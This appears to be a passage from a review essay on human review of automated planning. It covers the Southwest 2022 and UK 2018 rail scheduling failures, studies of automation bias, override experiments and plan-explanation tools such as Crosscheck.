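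The trouble began when a winter storm hit Denver and Chicago Midway, Southwest's two largest stations, at the same time. A quarter of its flight crews are based there. Crews usually work three-day sequences of flights, called pairings, so a crew that cannot leave Denver on the first day also misses its flights from other cities on the second and third. Watterson says schedulers can often fix this by sending the crew to catch up with its pairing or by calling in reserves, but this time too many pairings were broken.

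Southwest used separate programs to repair different parts of the schedule. One, known as the Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers, and another, SkySolver, reassigned crews. According to Murray, the Baker took little account of crews, so its plan could put an aircraft where no crew was available. SkySolver's solution could then conflict with that plan, even though each might look sound by itself.

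SkySolver also depended on an up-to-date record of each crew's assignment, and Southwest's schedulers could not keep that record current. Suppose, for illustration, that schedulers can process 300 changes an hour but cancellations create 400. After ten hours, they are 1,000 changes behind, and the record shows assignments as they stood two and a half hours earlier. A solver may then assign a flight leaving in an hour to a crew that has already gone somewhere else, and a validator that reads the same record will approve the choice.

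Watterson says the software never stopped working, but without current crew schedules it could not reassign crews. Late cancellations made this worse, because each one could undo a repair schedulers had just made. Schedulers began tracking crews by hand, and Murray reports that crews spent hours on hold trying to give their locations. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers. One spent five days at work without flying a plane and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from base. Southwest also operated 517 flights with no passengers to move aircraft and crews.

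On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. In the invented example, reducing new changes to 200 an hour would let schedulers clear the backlog in ten hours. Southwest returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems, which suggests that the volume of changes had caused much of the trouble. Murray argues that the mass cancellation was clumsy, because almost every cancelled flight still had a captain and a first officer assigned.

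The two sides disagree about how much to blame the technology. Murray quotes Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, as saying that it "wasn't a technology event" and that the software was having to solve problems already in the past. But Watterson acknowledged that the crew software needed a new function to handle a large backlog of broken pairings. Murray says other airlines used the same crew tool during the storm without trouble, and blames outdated procedures and Southwest's patchwork of systems. If so, the tool alone did not cause the failure, although those airlines may have had fewer crews out of place.

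It was still unknown whether crews and aircraft could carry out the repair plans. Southwest had reason to ask this earlier, because thunderstorms in Florida had disrupted its crew network in much the same way in October 2021 and led to more than 2,200 cancellations. Murray warned on a podcast in November 2022 that the airline was one thunderstorm away from a "complete meltdown". His union was a critic of management and had its own interests, but it made that prediction before the storm.

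Checking the age of the crew record could have warned staff when to stop relying on the solver. Southwest later improved a dashboard that alerts managers when operations approach set limits, gave crews better ways to report electronically, and arranged for extra staff to help as soon as a backlog appeared. Watterson says a national outage of a flight-safety notice system in January 2023 tested some of these measures, but that outage was much easier to handle because it did not leave crews scattered across the country for days.

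The U.S. Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million, 30 times its previous record for such a penalty (DOT, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown*, 2023). The fine was for breaches of consumer-protection law, including failing to help stranded travellers (The Hill, *Southwest fined record $140M over 2022 holiday meltdown*), so it does not settle the argument about the software.

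### The British rail timetable of May 2018

On 20 May 2018, Britain's railways introduced a timetable that changed 46% of train times. In the following weeks, up to 310 scheduled trains a day failed to run on Northern, which serves the north of England, and up to 470 on Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR), which runs trains through London. The main account is the interim report of the *Independent Inquiry into the Timetable Disruption in May 2018* (2018) by the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator. People made most of this timetable with the help of software, so it is a poor test of automated planning but a useful record of what happens when reviewers run out of time.

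A railway has to plan in stages. Network Rail, which owns the track, combines the train companies' requests into one timetable. Each company then assigns trains to the services, divides the work into drivers' duties, and gives those duties to particular drivers. A delay at the first stage leaves less time for all the others.

Engineers were electrifying a line near Manchester, and Northern had written its timetable assuming that electric trains could use the line by May. The engineers made a final attempt to catch up over Christmas but completed only 75% of the planned foundations. In January, the project's board postponed the work, and Northern had to rewrite its timetable around diesel trains in 16 weeks, a job that normally takes 40.

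The other delay came from a decision to start with fewer trains. GTR had planned for 24 trains an hour through central London, starting with 20. In October 2017, the government agreed to start with 18, and everyone involved assumed that planners could simply delete two more trains an hour. The deletions left unacceptable gaps in service at some stations, so GTR had to rewrite much of its timetable as well.

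| Step | Northern | GTR |
|---|---|---|
| Received a revised timetable (normally 26 weeks ahead) | 5 March, 11 weeks ahead | 9 April, 6 weeks ahead |
| Began consulting staff on drivers' duties | 17 April | 20 April |
| Posted drivers' rosters | Some after deadlines of 5–10 May | 18 May |
| Introduced the timetable | 20 May | 20 May |

Rushed planning can create a shortage of drivers even if the company employs enough. If a well-arranged set of duties needs 95 drivers and a hasty one needs 105, a company with 100 drivers can run its trains only with the first. GTR told the inquiry that with more time it could have fitted the work to the drivers it had. Drivers also have to know the route and the type of train, and neither company had enough drivers with the right training.

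People asked whether the timetable would work in practice but accepted weak answers. GTR estimated the number of drivers it needed from experience and professional judgement, and did not test its plans against foreseeable problems. An independent panel identified the supply of drivers as a critical risk but did not challenge GTR hard enough. On 9 May, Northern still expected to run a full service.

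In its final report, the Office of Rail and Road found that Network Rail and the train companies had no shared set of data about the track and running times, and often had to copy information between systems by hand. Network Rail estimated that this took about 10% of planners' time. Its planning system could detect conflicts between trains automatically, but planners were not using this feature, even though a 2014 trial had shown that it made timetabling faster and more accurate. The regulator concluded that these weaknesses made it harder to recover lost time but did not directly cause the disruption. Automatic conflict detection might have given reviewers more time, but it would not have revealed a shortage of trained drivers.

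The clearest lesson is that an operator can avoid being stuck with an unready plan by setting a date in advance, while the old plan is still usable, on which it will keep the old plan if the new one is not ready for review. The regulator thought disruption was probably unavoidable by January 2018, and that the last real chance to prevent it had been in autumn 2017. On 1 February, Northern asked to keep the old national timetable, but the industry refused. By then other companies had made commitments that depended on the new one, and undoing the changes would have been a large job. *ORR Inquiry into May 2018 timetable disruption* (Dangerfield, 2018), a letter from the passenger watchdog Transport Focus, criticised the failure to postpone the changes once it was clear that the timetable would be produced in a rush.

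The inquiry cannot show that more time would have been enough. It could not determine whether the change was simply too large, and nobody ran the timetable Network Rail issued in November, before the rewrites. It also could not say with confidence that GTR would have run a reliable service if the timetable had arrived on time. It relied on information that companies volunteered, and some of their accounts conflicted.

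### What case reports can show

The Remote Agent deadlock shows that a timing fault can survive thousands of clean test runs, but not how many other systems contain one. Likewise, the Boston, Southwest and British railway cases show that a schedule can pass its checks and still fail, but an operator cannot use them to estimate how often that will happen.

Failures are much more likely to be reported publicly than ordinary successes. Suppose organisations introduce 1,000 large schedules and ten fail. If investigators write about every failure but only one in 100 successes, a reader will find ten failures and about ten successes, so about half of the published cases will be failures even though the true failure rate is 1%.

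Prizes distort the record in the other direction by encouraging people to write up unusually good results. The Boston team was a finalist for one even though the district had withdrawn the start times. Schedules that worked adequately, with some complaints and repairs, are probably the least visible. A few appear in the British inquiry only because investigators asked other train companies about May 2018. Southeastern thought the new timetable had improved its service. ScotRail proposed keeping its existing timetable when its new trains were not ready, and Network Rail's planners made that work.

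Murray comes closer to giving a rate, with an average of one major operational failure at Southwest every 18 months since 2011. But the union decided which failures counted as major, and those failures had several causes, including a computer breakdown in 2016. The figure also covers only one airline.

Investigators also have the advantage of knowing the outcome, which can make earlier warnings look decisive. They can pick out the warnings that came true, but they seldom count similar ones that didn't. Network Rail's reports, for example, had rated the Manchester electrification amber or red for risk since September 2017. To judge how much notice managers should have taken, we would need to know how many other projects had the same ratings and still finished on time.

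## Measurements of people reviewing and changing machine plans

Researchers can't work out how often reviewers catch bad plans without knowing how many bad plans the reviewers saw, and case reports seldom include that number. Some researchers have therefore given people plans with known flaws. Others have analysed errors that hospitals recorded, or measured how a company's results changed when staff altered a machine's decisions.

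Much of this work concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough independent checking. An experiment with airline pilots shows that this bias can occur even when people check a lot.

### Thirty pilots and a poor suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around storms. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours' experience of commercial flying. Each used one of three versions of a planning tool, assigned at random, with ten pilots to a version:

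- **Sketching:** The pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out altitudes, time and fuel.
- **On request:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** The computer also proposed a route at the start, one that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

All the pilots had the same weather data and planned the same four flights in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made a particular choice.

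| Flight | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | The computer's northern route (reasonable) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | A northern route (faster) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's eastern route (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | A northern route (a matter of judgement) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Layton and colleagues chose the Cheyenne flight because the computer would recommend a poor route for it. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so its first proposed route ran between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged across the route. Four of the ten pilots who saw this proposal at the start accepted it, but only one of the ten who had to sketch a route chose the same path.

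With such small groups, that difference could easily be chance. If the version of the tool had no effect, two groups of ten would still differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. The evidence from the Portland flight is much stronger, and it helps explain what may have gone wrong on the way to San Antonio.

On the Portland flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of those who sketched their own routes stayed farther from it than the computer's route did. To sketch a route, they had to decide where to turn after one waypoint. They zoomed in, saw how close the direct line came to the forecast storm, and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable, so the difference did no harm. Layton and colleagues admit they had not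 foreseen it, because they too had overlooked the uncertainty in this forecast.

The pilots who accepted the bad route to San Antonio had done some checking first. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of those who sketched. Several created the better, western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then went back to the computer's route without considering whether the storms near it might move. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Telling these pilots to check more carefully might not have helped, because they were already checking but overlooked the storms' possible movement.

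The computer's suggestions also prevented mistakes. On the Oakland flight, the storm looked smaller to the south, but flying that way meant headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and added eight minutes. Four of the pilots who sketched their routes went south, and three of them never opened the wind display. On the Cheyenne flight, another pilot sketched a path around the whole storm system that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. Removing the suggestions would avoid some bad advice but allow more errors of this kind.

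*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports on these pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan routes from the ground. "Brittle" software works well in the situations its designers expected and fails badly in others. Smith concludes that a suggestion made early in people's own evaluation can change how they see the situation and judge the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

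The pilots' results are weaker evidence about timing. On the Cheyenne flight, three pilots chose the bad route when they could ask for a suggestion, and four did when one appeared immediately. These numbers are almost the same, so seeing a finished route at all may matter more than seeing it early. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give some pilots the same suggestion only after they had drawn their own route.

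Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. But they warn that pilots may then consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one.

### Letting the machine criticise the person's plan

Another proposal reverses the roles. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes a *critiquing system*, in which a person proposes a plan and the program then reviews it, points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives. According to a technical report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, such a program can be useful even if its knowledge is limited.

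For the flight to San Antonio, for example, a program that proposes a good route has to weigh wind, fuel, turbulence and the chance that the forecast is wrong, while a program that criticises routes may need only a rule such as "warn the pilot if the route passes between two severe storms that are close together". If nobody has written that rule, the program will fail to warn about a bad route, but it will not have suggested that route to the pilot. It can still do harm by objecting to a good plan. A program that warned against all turbulence would have objected to the western route, for much the same reason that several pilots rejected it.

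Critiquing also requires a person who can write the plan. A person can realistically do this for one flight, or for the few hours of work on Beagle 2 that VAL checked, but nobody can draft a month's roster for 322 pilots for a program to criticise. For large plans, people could propose one part at a time, much as MAPGEN's users did when they avoided automatic plans for the whole day.

### How many errors physicists find in radiotherapy plans

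Radiotherapy offers many more measurements of human review. Staff, or increasingly software, first outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan. Optimisation software then works out how to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the organs, and a medical physicist reviews the plan before treatment starts. One professional guideline lists 135 items for the physicist to check, according to *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites an estimate of about 270 steps between a patient's first consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning.

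Ford and colleagues used 4,407 incidents reported at two academic clinics to estimate how well the usual checks work. For the most serious incidents, they found that the two most effective checks were the physicist's first review and the weekly review of patients' charts, according to *Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic*. Later papers differ slightly on how effective the first review is. *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy* gives 63%. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* gives both 60% and 67%, and notes that even the 60% assumes the physicist performs the check perfectly.

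Most single checks would have caught fewer than half of the errors, but a combination of seven would have caught 97%. That leaves three errors in 100 missed, compared with 37 for a single review that catches 63%. Combining checks helps only if they miss different errors. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if they miss the same errors.

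These percentages apply only to errors that somebody noticed and reported. If every check tends to miss a certain kind of error, that error may never be recorded, and the combined rate will look better than it is. According to the paper on the checklist, Gopan and colleagues found a similar rate for the physicist's review, which caught 67% of 113 errors and missed about 37.

### Errors planted in automated treatment plans

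Researchers can measure missed errors directly by planting errors for reviewers to find. Court, Douglas and colleagues tested a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated* (2026). This software, intended for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, outlines the organs and creates the whole treatment plan. A person enters only the dose, the areas to treat and the *margin*, a layer of tissue around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning.

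The team created plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values in five of the plans. Some had a dose of 66 gray instead of 60. Others had a margin of 3 millimetres all round, when the clinic's instructions required 4 at the back and 6 elsewhere, and one had both errors. Five physicists, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed all 20 plans as they would in normal work, without knowing what the study was about.

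The physicists did fairly well on doses. They found 80% of the wrong ones, according to Court and colleagues, and never flagged a correct one. (The exact rate is uncertain, because the text counts two wrong doses in the second half of the plans and the list of cases shows one. If the list is right, the rate is 70%.)

They did much worse on margins. The false alarms in this table follow from the percentages in the paper:

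| Physicist | Wrong margins caught (of 4) | Correct margins flagged as wrong (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Physicists D and E did not comment on margins. Physicist A caught every wrong margin but flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and flagging all 20 without looking would have caught them too. Physicist C did best but would still be hard to rely on in a clinic where errors are rare. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, C would raise about 37 false alarms for every real error, and colleagues would probably soon stop taking C's warnings seriously.

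Margins are hard to check because they are three-dimensional and only a few millimetres wide. Two of the physicists measured them by hand on the screen. Another recreated them in a different planning program, but programs differ slightly in how they expand an outline, so a correct margin could look wrong.

The team tried to help by labelling each target's margin as standard or non-standard in half of the plans. This made no difference, perhaps because nobody expected to find that information in a name. In a third round, the team added an outline 5 millimetres outside each target for comparison, which didn't help either. However, one physicist who had ignored margins started flagging them in that round, after learning they were an issue.

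The plans looked acceptable because the software had met every dose requirement for the targets it was given. The median dose that reached at least 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57, when measured against the correct targets. A validator that used the typed margin would have approved these plans, but a program that compared that margin with the clinic's instructions would have caught all four errors immediately.

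Court and colleagues did not give the physicists the form on which the wrong margins were entered, because they believe many reviewers never look at such documents. A clinic that made reviewers read the form might get better results. They also suggest filling in each clinic's usual margins automatically and warning users who change them. They have not yet tested these ideas.

### What automatic checks leave for people

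Programs can do some of the checking that physicists do badly or slowly. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* describes a clinic that introduced a plan-checking program in February 2015. Over the next six months, physicists found 67% fewer errors in the reference dose. Errors involving bolus, a material placed on the skin to raise the dose near the surface, fell by over 70%. Prescription errors remained common because staff still entered prescriptions by hand.

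Yet the physicists found about four errors a day in total, much as before. They may have used the time saved to look for other errors, or had more plans to review. Only some of them kept records, and they did so on 44 days. The number of errors reviewers find is generally a poor measure of a plan's quality, because it also rises when they look harder.

Clinics can also look for errors that none of their checks cover. In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022) had ten physicists review 46 high-risk ways a plan could go wrong and identify the step in their own process that would catch each one. This can reveal a missing check, but not whether people carry out the existing ones. At Court's clinic, for example, a margin check would have appeared on such a list even though two of the five physicists did not perform it.

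*Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC)* concludes from six years of experience that its team needed an automatic check, a standard plan document and a checklist together.

### When people change the machine's decisions

Reviewers can also make a good plan worse through *overrides*, their changes to a machine's plan or recommendation. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could overrule the company's decision software. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

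That average combines two effects of the merchants' overrides, which increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for products whose sales were steady or declining. This is probably because the software has little sales history for a new part, whereas a merchant may know that a popular car model is reaching the age at which that part wears out. For an older part, years of sales data may be a better guide than the merchant's knowledge. The retailer would therefore probably do better by allowing overrides only for growing products than by allowing all overrides or none.

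Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found similarly mixed results at Zalando, a European online retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can change them. In two field experiments covering about 700,000 products, some of the managers' changes helped the company and others harmed it. The researchers could predict which changes were likely to help. A company that can do this can get a second opinion on only the doubtful changes, rather than always trusting its managers or always trusting its software.

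Some overrides seem to come from habit more than from special knowledge. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers constantly put off orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. If they were reacting to local events, such as a street festival, their changes would probably vary more with circumstances.

Software at the Chinese company Alibaba told warehouse workers which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's slides about the study, about three-quarters of the changes in box size were to a larger box, and packing took 50% longer when workers switched. Some of that extra time may be because the orders were awkward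 and would have taken longer in any box.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the changes. Sometimes a worker had information the software lacked, and so had a better solution. At other times the software's solution was correct but too hard to carry out. For example, five items might fit in a small box only if the worker turns two of them on their sides and puts the longest in last. The software can compute this arrangement instantly, but a worker with hundreds of orders to pack may try once, give up and fetch a larger box.

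The researchers therefore changed the software to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a large experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new version, the new version reduced switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. The company may use more cardboard with the new version, since some workers would have managed with the smaller box.

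Amazon appears to be considering the opposite approach. In July 2026, Business Insider reported that warehouse managers were overriding or switching off software that recommends moving workers between areas every few minutes. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), their reasons included that the software had overreacted to brief lulls and had taken people away from urgent work. Internal planning documents called for "hard enforcement" of the software's recommendations by the end of the year. Amazon responded that the report's premise was wrong, that it was testing the tools at only a few sites, and that managers still made the final decisions.

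Amazon staff also wrote that they could not really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自動化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report.

When a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened if the manager had followed it. But Amazon could measure the effect of allowing overrides without enforcing the software everywhere. It could require managers to follow the software on randomly chosen shifts, let them override it on the others, and compare the results.

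Watching people at work can reveal practical knowledge that the software lacks. Esquirol's *Constraint oriented cooperative scheduling* describes a project at a Dassault Aviation aircraft workshop in Argenteuil, France. Researchers studied the workshop to design a program that would build schedules with its operators, whose know-how was missing from the formal models. Observation of this kind can explain why an operator moves a job, perhaps because one machine drifts out of adjustment after lunch. Showing whether the move improved the schedule also requires measuring what happens when the job isn't moved.

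### Why the results disagree

It may seem odd that hospitals depend on human review while a retailer loses money from it. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Let *q* be the share of plans that are bad, *d* the chance that a reviewer fixes a bad one, and *f* the chance that a reviewer spoils a good one. If a fix gains *G* and a spoiled plan costs *C*, the average value of review per plan, before paying the reviewer, is

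q × d × G − (1 − q) × f × C.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are bad, and a reviewer fixes 60% of those but spoils 5% of the good ones. The reviewer then fixes 12 plans and spoils 49. If each fix is worth $10,000 and each spoiled plan costs $100, the organisation gains $115,100. If each fix is worth only $200, it loses $2,500. In radiotherapy, unlike in stock decisions, the stakes are unbalanced. A missed error can injure a patient, while a false alarm may only require a second look, so even a mediocre reviewer can be worth having.

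The studies also measure different parts of this formula. Court and colleagues planted errors, so they could measure how often physicists caught wrong margins and how often they flagged correct ones. But they set the share of bad plans themselves, at five in 20, which was probably far higher than in a real clinic, where reviewers who hardly ever see an error may become less alert. Hospital incident records come from real work but omit the errors nobody noticed. The car-parts experiment measured the overall effect on profitability, which is what the retailer cares about, but that figure doesn't separate the mistakes merchants corrected from those they introduced.

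People may also behave differently when the consequences are real. The pilots had no passengers, and no patient was waiting for the physicists' plans. Real danger might have made them more careful, but a real flight or a busy clinic would have given them less time. A shop manager's interests may differ from the company's. For example, customers complain to the manager about an empty shelf, while the company pays for unsold stock.

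A study with planted errors measures little of what reviewers can notice beyond those errors. The physicists in Court's study also raised concerns about the quality of the outlines, unmet dose limits and a patient's artificial hip, for which the plan had not corrected the tissue density. None of these comments counted towards their detection rates, although some of the problems might have mattered to a patient.

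## Explaining plans to the people who must approve them

A *plan explanation* answers a question about a plan, such as why it includes an action or leaves out a request. MAPGEN's users avoided fully automatic plans partly because they could not answer such questions at the approval meeting. Researchers have since built tools that produce explanations and tested them with people. People generally like these tools and sometimes choose better plans with them, but there is little evidence on whether explanations help anyone notice a bad plan.

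### Finding out why the planner rejected an activity

Perseverance's planner places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed, so it may reject a low-priority activity because a more important one has taken its only possible time. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how Crosscheck, a tool for the rover's planning team, explains such a rejection. The tool first looks for the activity that left no room for the rejected one, and then for the constraints that conflict.

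Suppose the invented rover's day now lasts until 15:30, and its battery starts full, so energy is not a concern. Scientists have added a sky picture, a 30-minute dust measurement at any time after the drive, and a weather reading at exactly 14:50. They also want a 20-minute soil reading after the drive, between 14:10 and 14:50, when the ground is warmest. The rover still does one thing at a time. The soil reading has the lowest priority, and the planner leaves it out.

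| Priority | Activity | Time in the plan | Does the soil reading fit if it comes next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relay pass | 14:00–14:10 | |
| 2 | Preheat motors | 12:00–12:30 | |
| 3 | Drive | 12:30–13:30 | Yes (first trial) |
| 4 | Take images | 13:35–13:50 | Yes (third trial) |
| 5 | Dust measurement | 14:10–14:40 | No (second trial) |
| 6 | Sky picture | 13:50–13:55 | |
| 7 | Weather reading | 14:50–15:00 | No (original run) |

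Crosscheck uses binary search to find which activity kept the soil reading out of the plan. It moves the reading to different places in the priority order and runs the planner each time. It starts about halfway up, after the first three activities. The reading fits there, so a later activity must be blocking it. The reading also fits after four activities but not after five, so the fifth, the dust measurement, took the last suitable time. With 100 activities ahead of the rejected one, this search would take about seven trials.

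The search works because the planner never moves an activity once it is scheduled, so adding other activities can only leave less room for the rejected one. The exception is an activity that creates a condition the rejected one needs, such as a stowed drill. Crosscheck ignores that requirement in a trial unless the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

Next, with the first five activities in place, Crosscheck works out when each constraint would allow the soil reading:

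- **Time window:** 14:10–14:50
- **After the drive:** 13:30–15:30
- **Nothing else running:** 14:40–15:30 (the gap from 13:50 to 14:00 is too short)

Each constraint on its own leaves at least 20 minutes, so Crosscheck compares them in pairs. The time window and the drive are compatible, and so are the drive and the rule about doing one thing at a time. But the time window and that rule together leave only the ten minutes from 14:40 to 14:50. These two constraints are a *minimal conflicting set*, meaning they cannot both hold, but either could hold without the other. If every pair had worked, Crosscheck would have tried groups of three, and so on.

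Agrawal and colleagues report that no minimal set in a realistic plan had more than three members, whereas MAPGEN's lists could contain hundreds. This may be partly because Crosscheck first merges all the constraints of one kind, so a set of three can represent more than three individual constraints.

If the scientists tell the planner not to start the dust measurement before 15:00, all eight activities fit. Extending the soil reading's window to 15:00 would fail because the weather reading starts at 14:50. Crosscheck reports only the first obstacle, so it would show this one only after someone had made the change and run the planner again.

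Some rejections have no single cause. If the battery would fall too low, Crosscheck lists every earlier activity by energy use. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, preheating the wheels and the arm used more than 90% of the listed energy, so moving a small scientific observation would have made little difference.

The evidence that Crosscheck helps comes from weekly sessions during its development, in which the mission's science planners built plans and diagnosed rejected activities. Agrawal and colleagues report that Crosscheck's short notes alone were usually enough for the planners to tell what to change, although some terms were unfamiliar and new users would need training. The sessions had no comparison group, and the report gives no success rates or times. They show that the intended users could work with the tool, but not how much faster or more accurate it made them.

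Crosscheck was in daily use by March 2021, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). At the time, the ground scheduler automatically arranged only the rover's sleep and heating. When the team later gave the rover its own planner, Crosscheck helped staff find activities that would not fit before they sent the plan to Mars. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (2025), Connell, Reich and colleagues recall that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust was often harder than developing the software.

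### "Why this and not that?"

People also ask about activities that are in the plan, sometimes only to learn what an action is for. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a power grid planner that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to prepare for the evening peak in demand, when the grid would be too heavily loaded to change. A reader could easily miss that connection in a long plan.

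More often, the person asking has an alternative in mind. A *contrastive explanation* compares the planner's choice with that alternative. Fox and colleagues propose following the plan up to the disputed point, substituting the person's choice, and replanning from there. But the planner may undo that choice. If a user asks why a rover doesn't go east first, the new plan may send it east and straight back. Forbidding an immediate return doesn't fully solve this, because the planner can still get back to the original plan by a longer route. The explanation can then at least show how much worse the detour makes the plan.

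In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn a user's question about a plan into an extra constraint on the whole plan. The same planner solves the constrained problem, the validator VAL checks the new plan against the original rules, and the user sees both plans side by side. The user can then ask another question about either plan.

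In one example, two warehouse robots put pallets on shelves. The original plan takes 20 minutes, and one robot prepares a shelf about eight minutes in. If a manager asks why the robot doesn't do this at least eight minutes later, the planner produces a plan with that delay, which takes 27.5 minutes. The answer is that the delay would add 7.5 minutes.

Krarup and colleagues timed this method on 840 randomly generated questions. Answering a question typically took less than four seconds longer than making the original plan. But for 86 questions, the planner found no plan in the time allowed, usually three minutes. A user then wouldn't know whether the alternative was impossible or the planner just needed more time.

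Some of the random questions led to better plans, including one about a third shorter than the original. An extra constraint can never improve an optimal plan, so a better alternative proves that the original was not optimal. Contrastive questions are therefore an easy way to test a plan's quality, but a worse alternative doesn't prove that the original was optimal, because the planner may have missed a better one.

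Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three situations and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% were contrastive. By far the most common question, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a particular action. Only 17 questions were about why an action was missing, which is the kind Crosscheck answers. But the participants had not requested any of the activities themselves, and a scientist whose own observation is missing would probably ask about that first.

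### Goals that exclude one another

*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) points out that an alternative plan may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the user's question. If a user asks for one more delivery and the new plan drops two others, one of those omissions may result only from how the planner happened to search.

They therefore propose explaining what all the alternatives have in common. A *plan property* is anything that is true or false of a plan, such as "the parcel reaches the shop" or "the truck avoids the bridge". If no plan can have both of two properties, choosing one means giving up the other. Someone who asks why the plan lacks a property can then be told which other property they would have to give up to get it.

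In one example, a truck has 13 units of fuel and three packages to deliver. It can deliver any two but not all three. If a user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that delivering it would mean leaving out at least one of the others. With 16 units of fuel, the truck can deliver all three.

To find these conflicts, a program can first run a planner to check whether any plan achieves all the goals. If none does, the program removes one goal at a time and runs the planner again, until it reaches sets in which removing any goal makes the rest achievable. In the worst case, the number of sets to test doubles with each extra goal, so 15 goals could require 32,768 runs of the planner. The program can skip many of these runs, since a plan that achieves five goals also achieves any four of them.

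*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives a delivery problem with 11 desired properties and ten minimal conflicts. Some of the conflicts are obvious, such as the one between delivering a package to the post office and delivering it to the packing station. But few people would notice that keeping the red truck off one road makes it impossible for a single truck to handle two particular packages.

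These conflicts hold for every possible plan, whereas Crosscheck's depend on the order in which the planner placed the activities. For the small rover, Crosscheck reports a conflict between the dust measurement and the soil reading, but both fit if the dust measurement starts at 15:00. Eifler and colleagues' method would report no conflict. To give this stronger answer, the planner has to prove that certain plans do not exist, which can be very hard. The answer also doesn't include the reason two goals conflict, such as that the truck would run out of fuel.

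### When the person and the planner disagree about the facts

A person may also object to a sound plan because they misunderstand how the machine works. *Model reconciliation* means telling them where their understanding differs from the planner's domain model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model. An explanation is complete if it makes the planner's plan optimal in the corrected model as well. The best explanation is usually the shortest complete one, because people find long lists hard to absorb.

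One example is Fetch, a robot with one long arm, which has to move a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the risk will think tucking in the arm is a waste of time. The shortest explanation is "moving requires a tucked arm". Once the person knows this, they couldn't make a better plan themselves.

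This explanation leaves out the crouching because tucking in the arm also lowers the robot's body. The explanation is enough for this plan, but the person still doesn't know that the robot has to crouch and might misjudge a later plan. Chakraborti and colleagues describe longer explanations that remain valid whatever else the person learns.

To choose the right correction, the program needs an accurate description of what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume it has one, but acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn it. Learning this would be difficult with one user and much harder at a meeting of scientists and engineers who each know different things. Krarup and colleagues' method avoids the problem by letting people ask about whatever surprises them.

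### What the user studies measured

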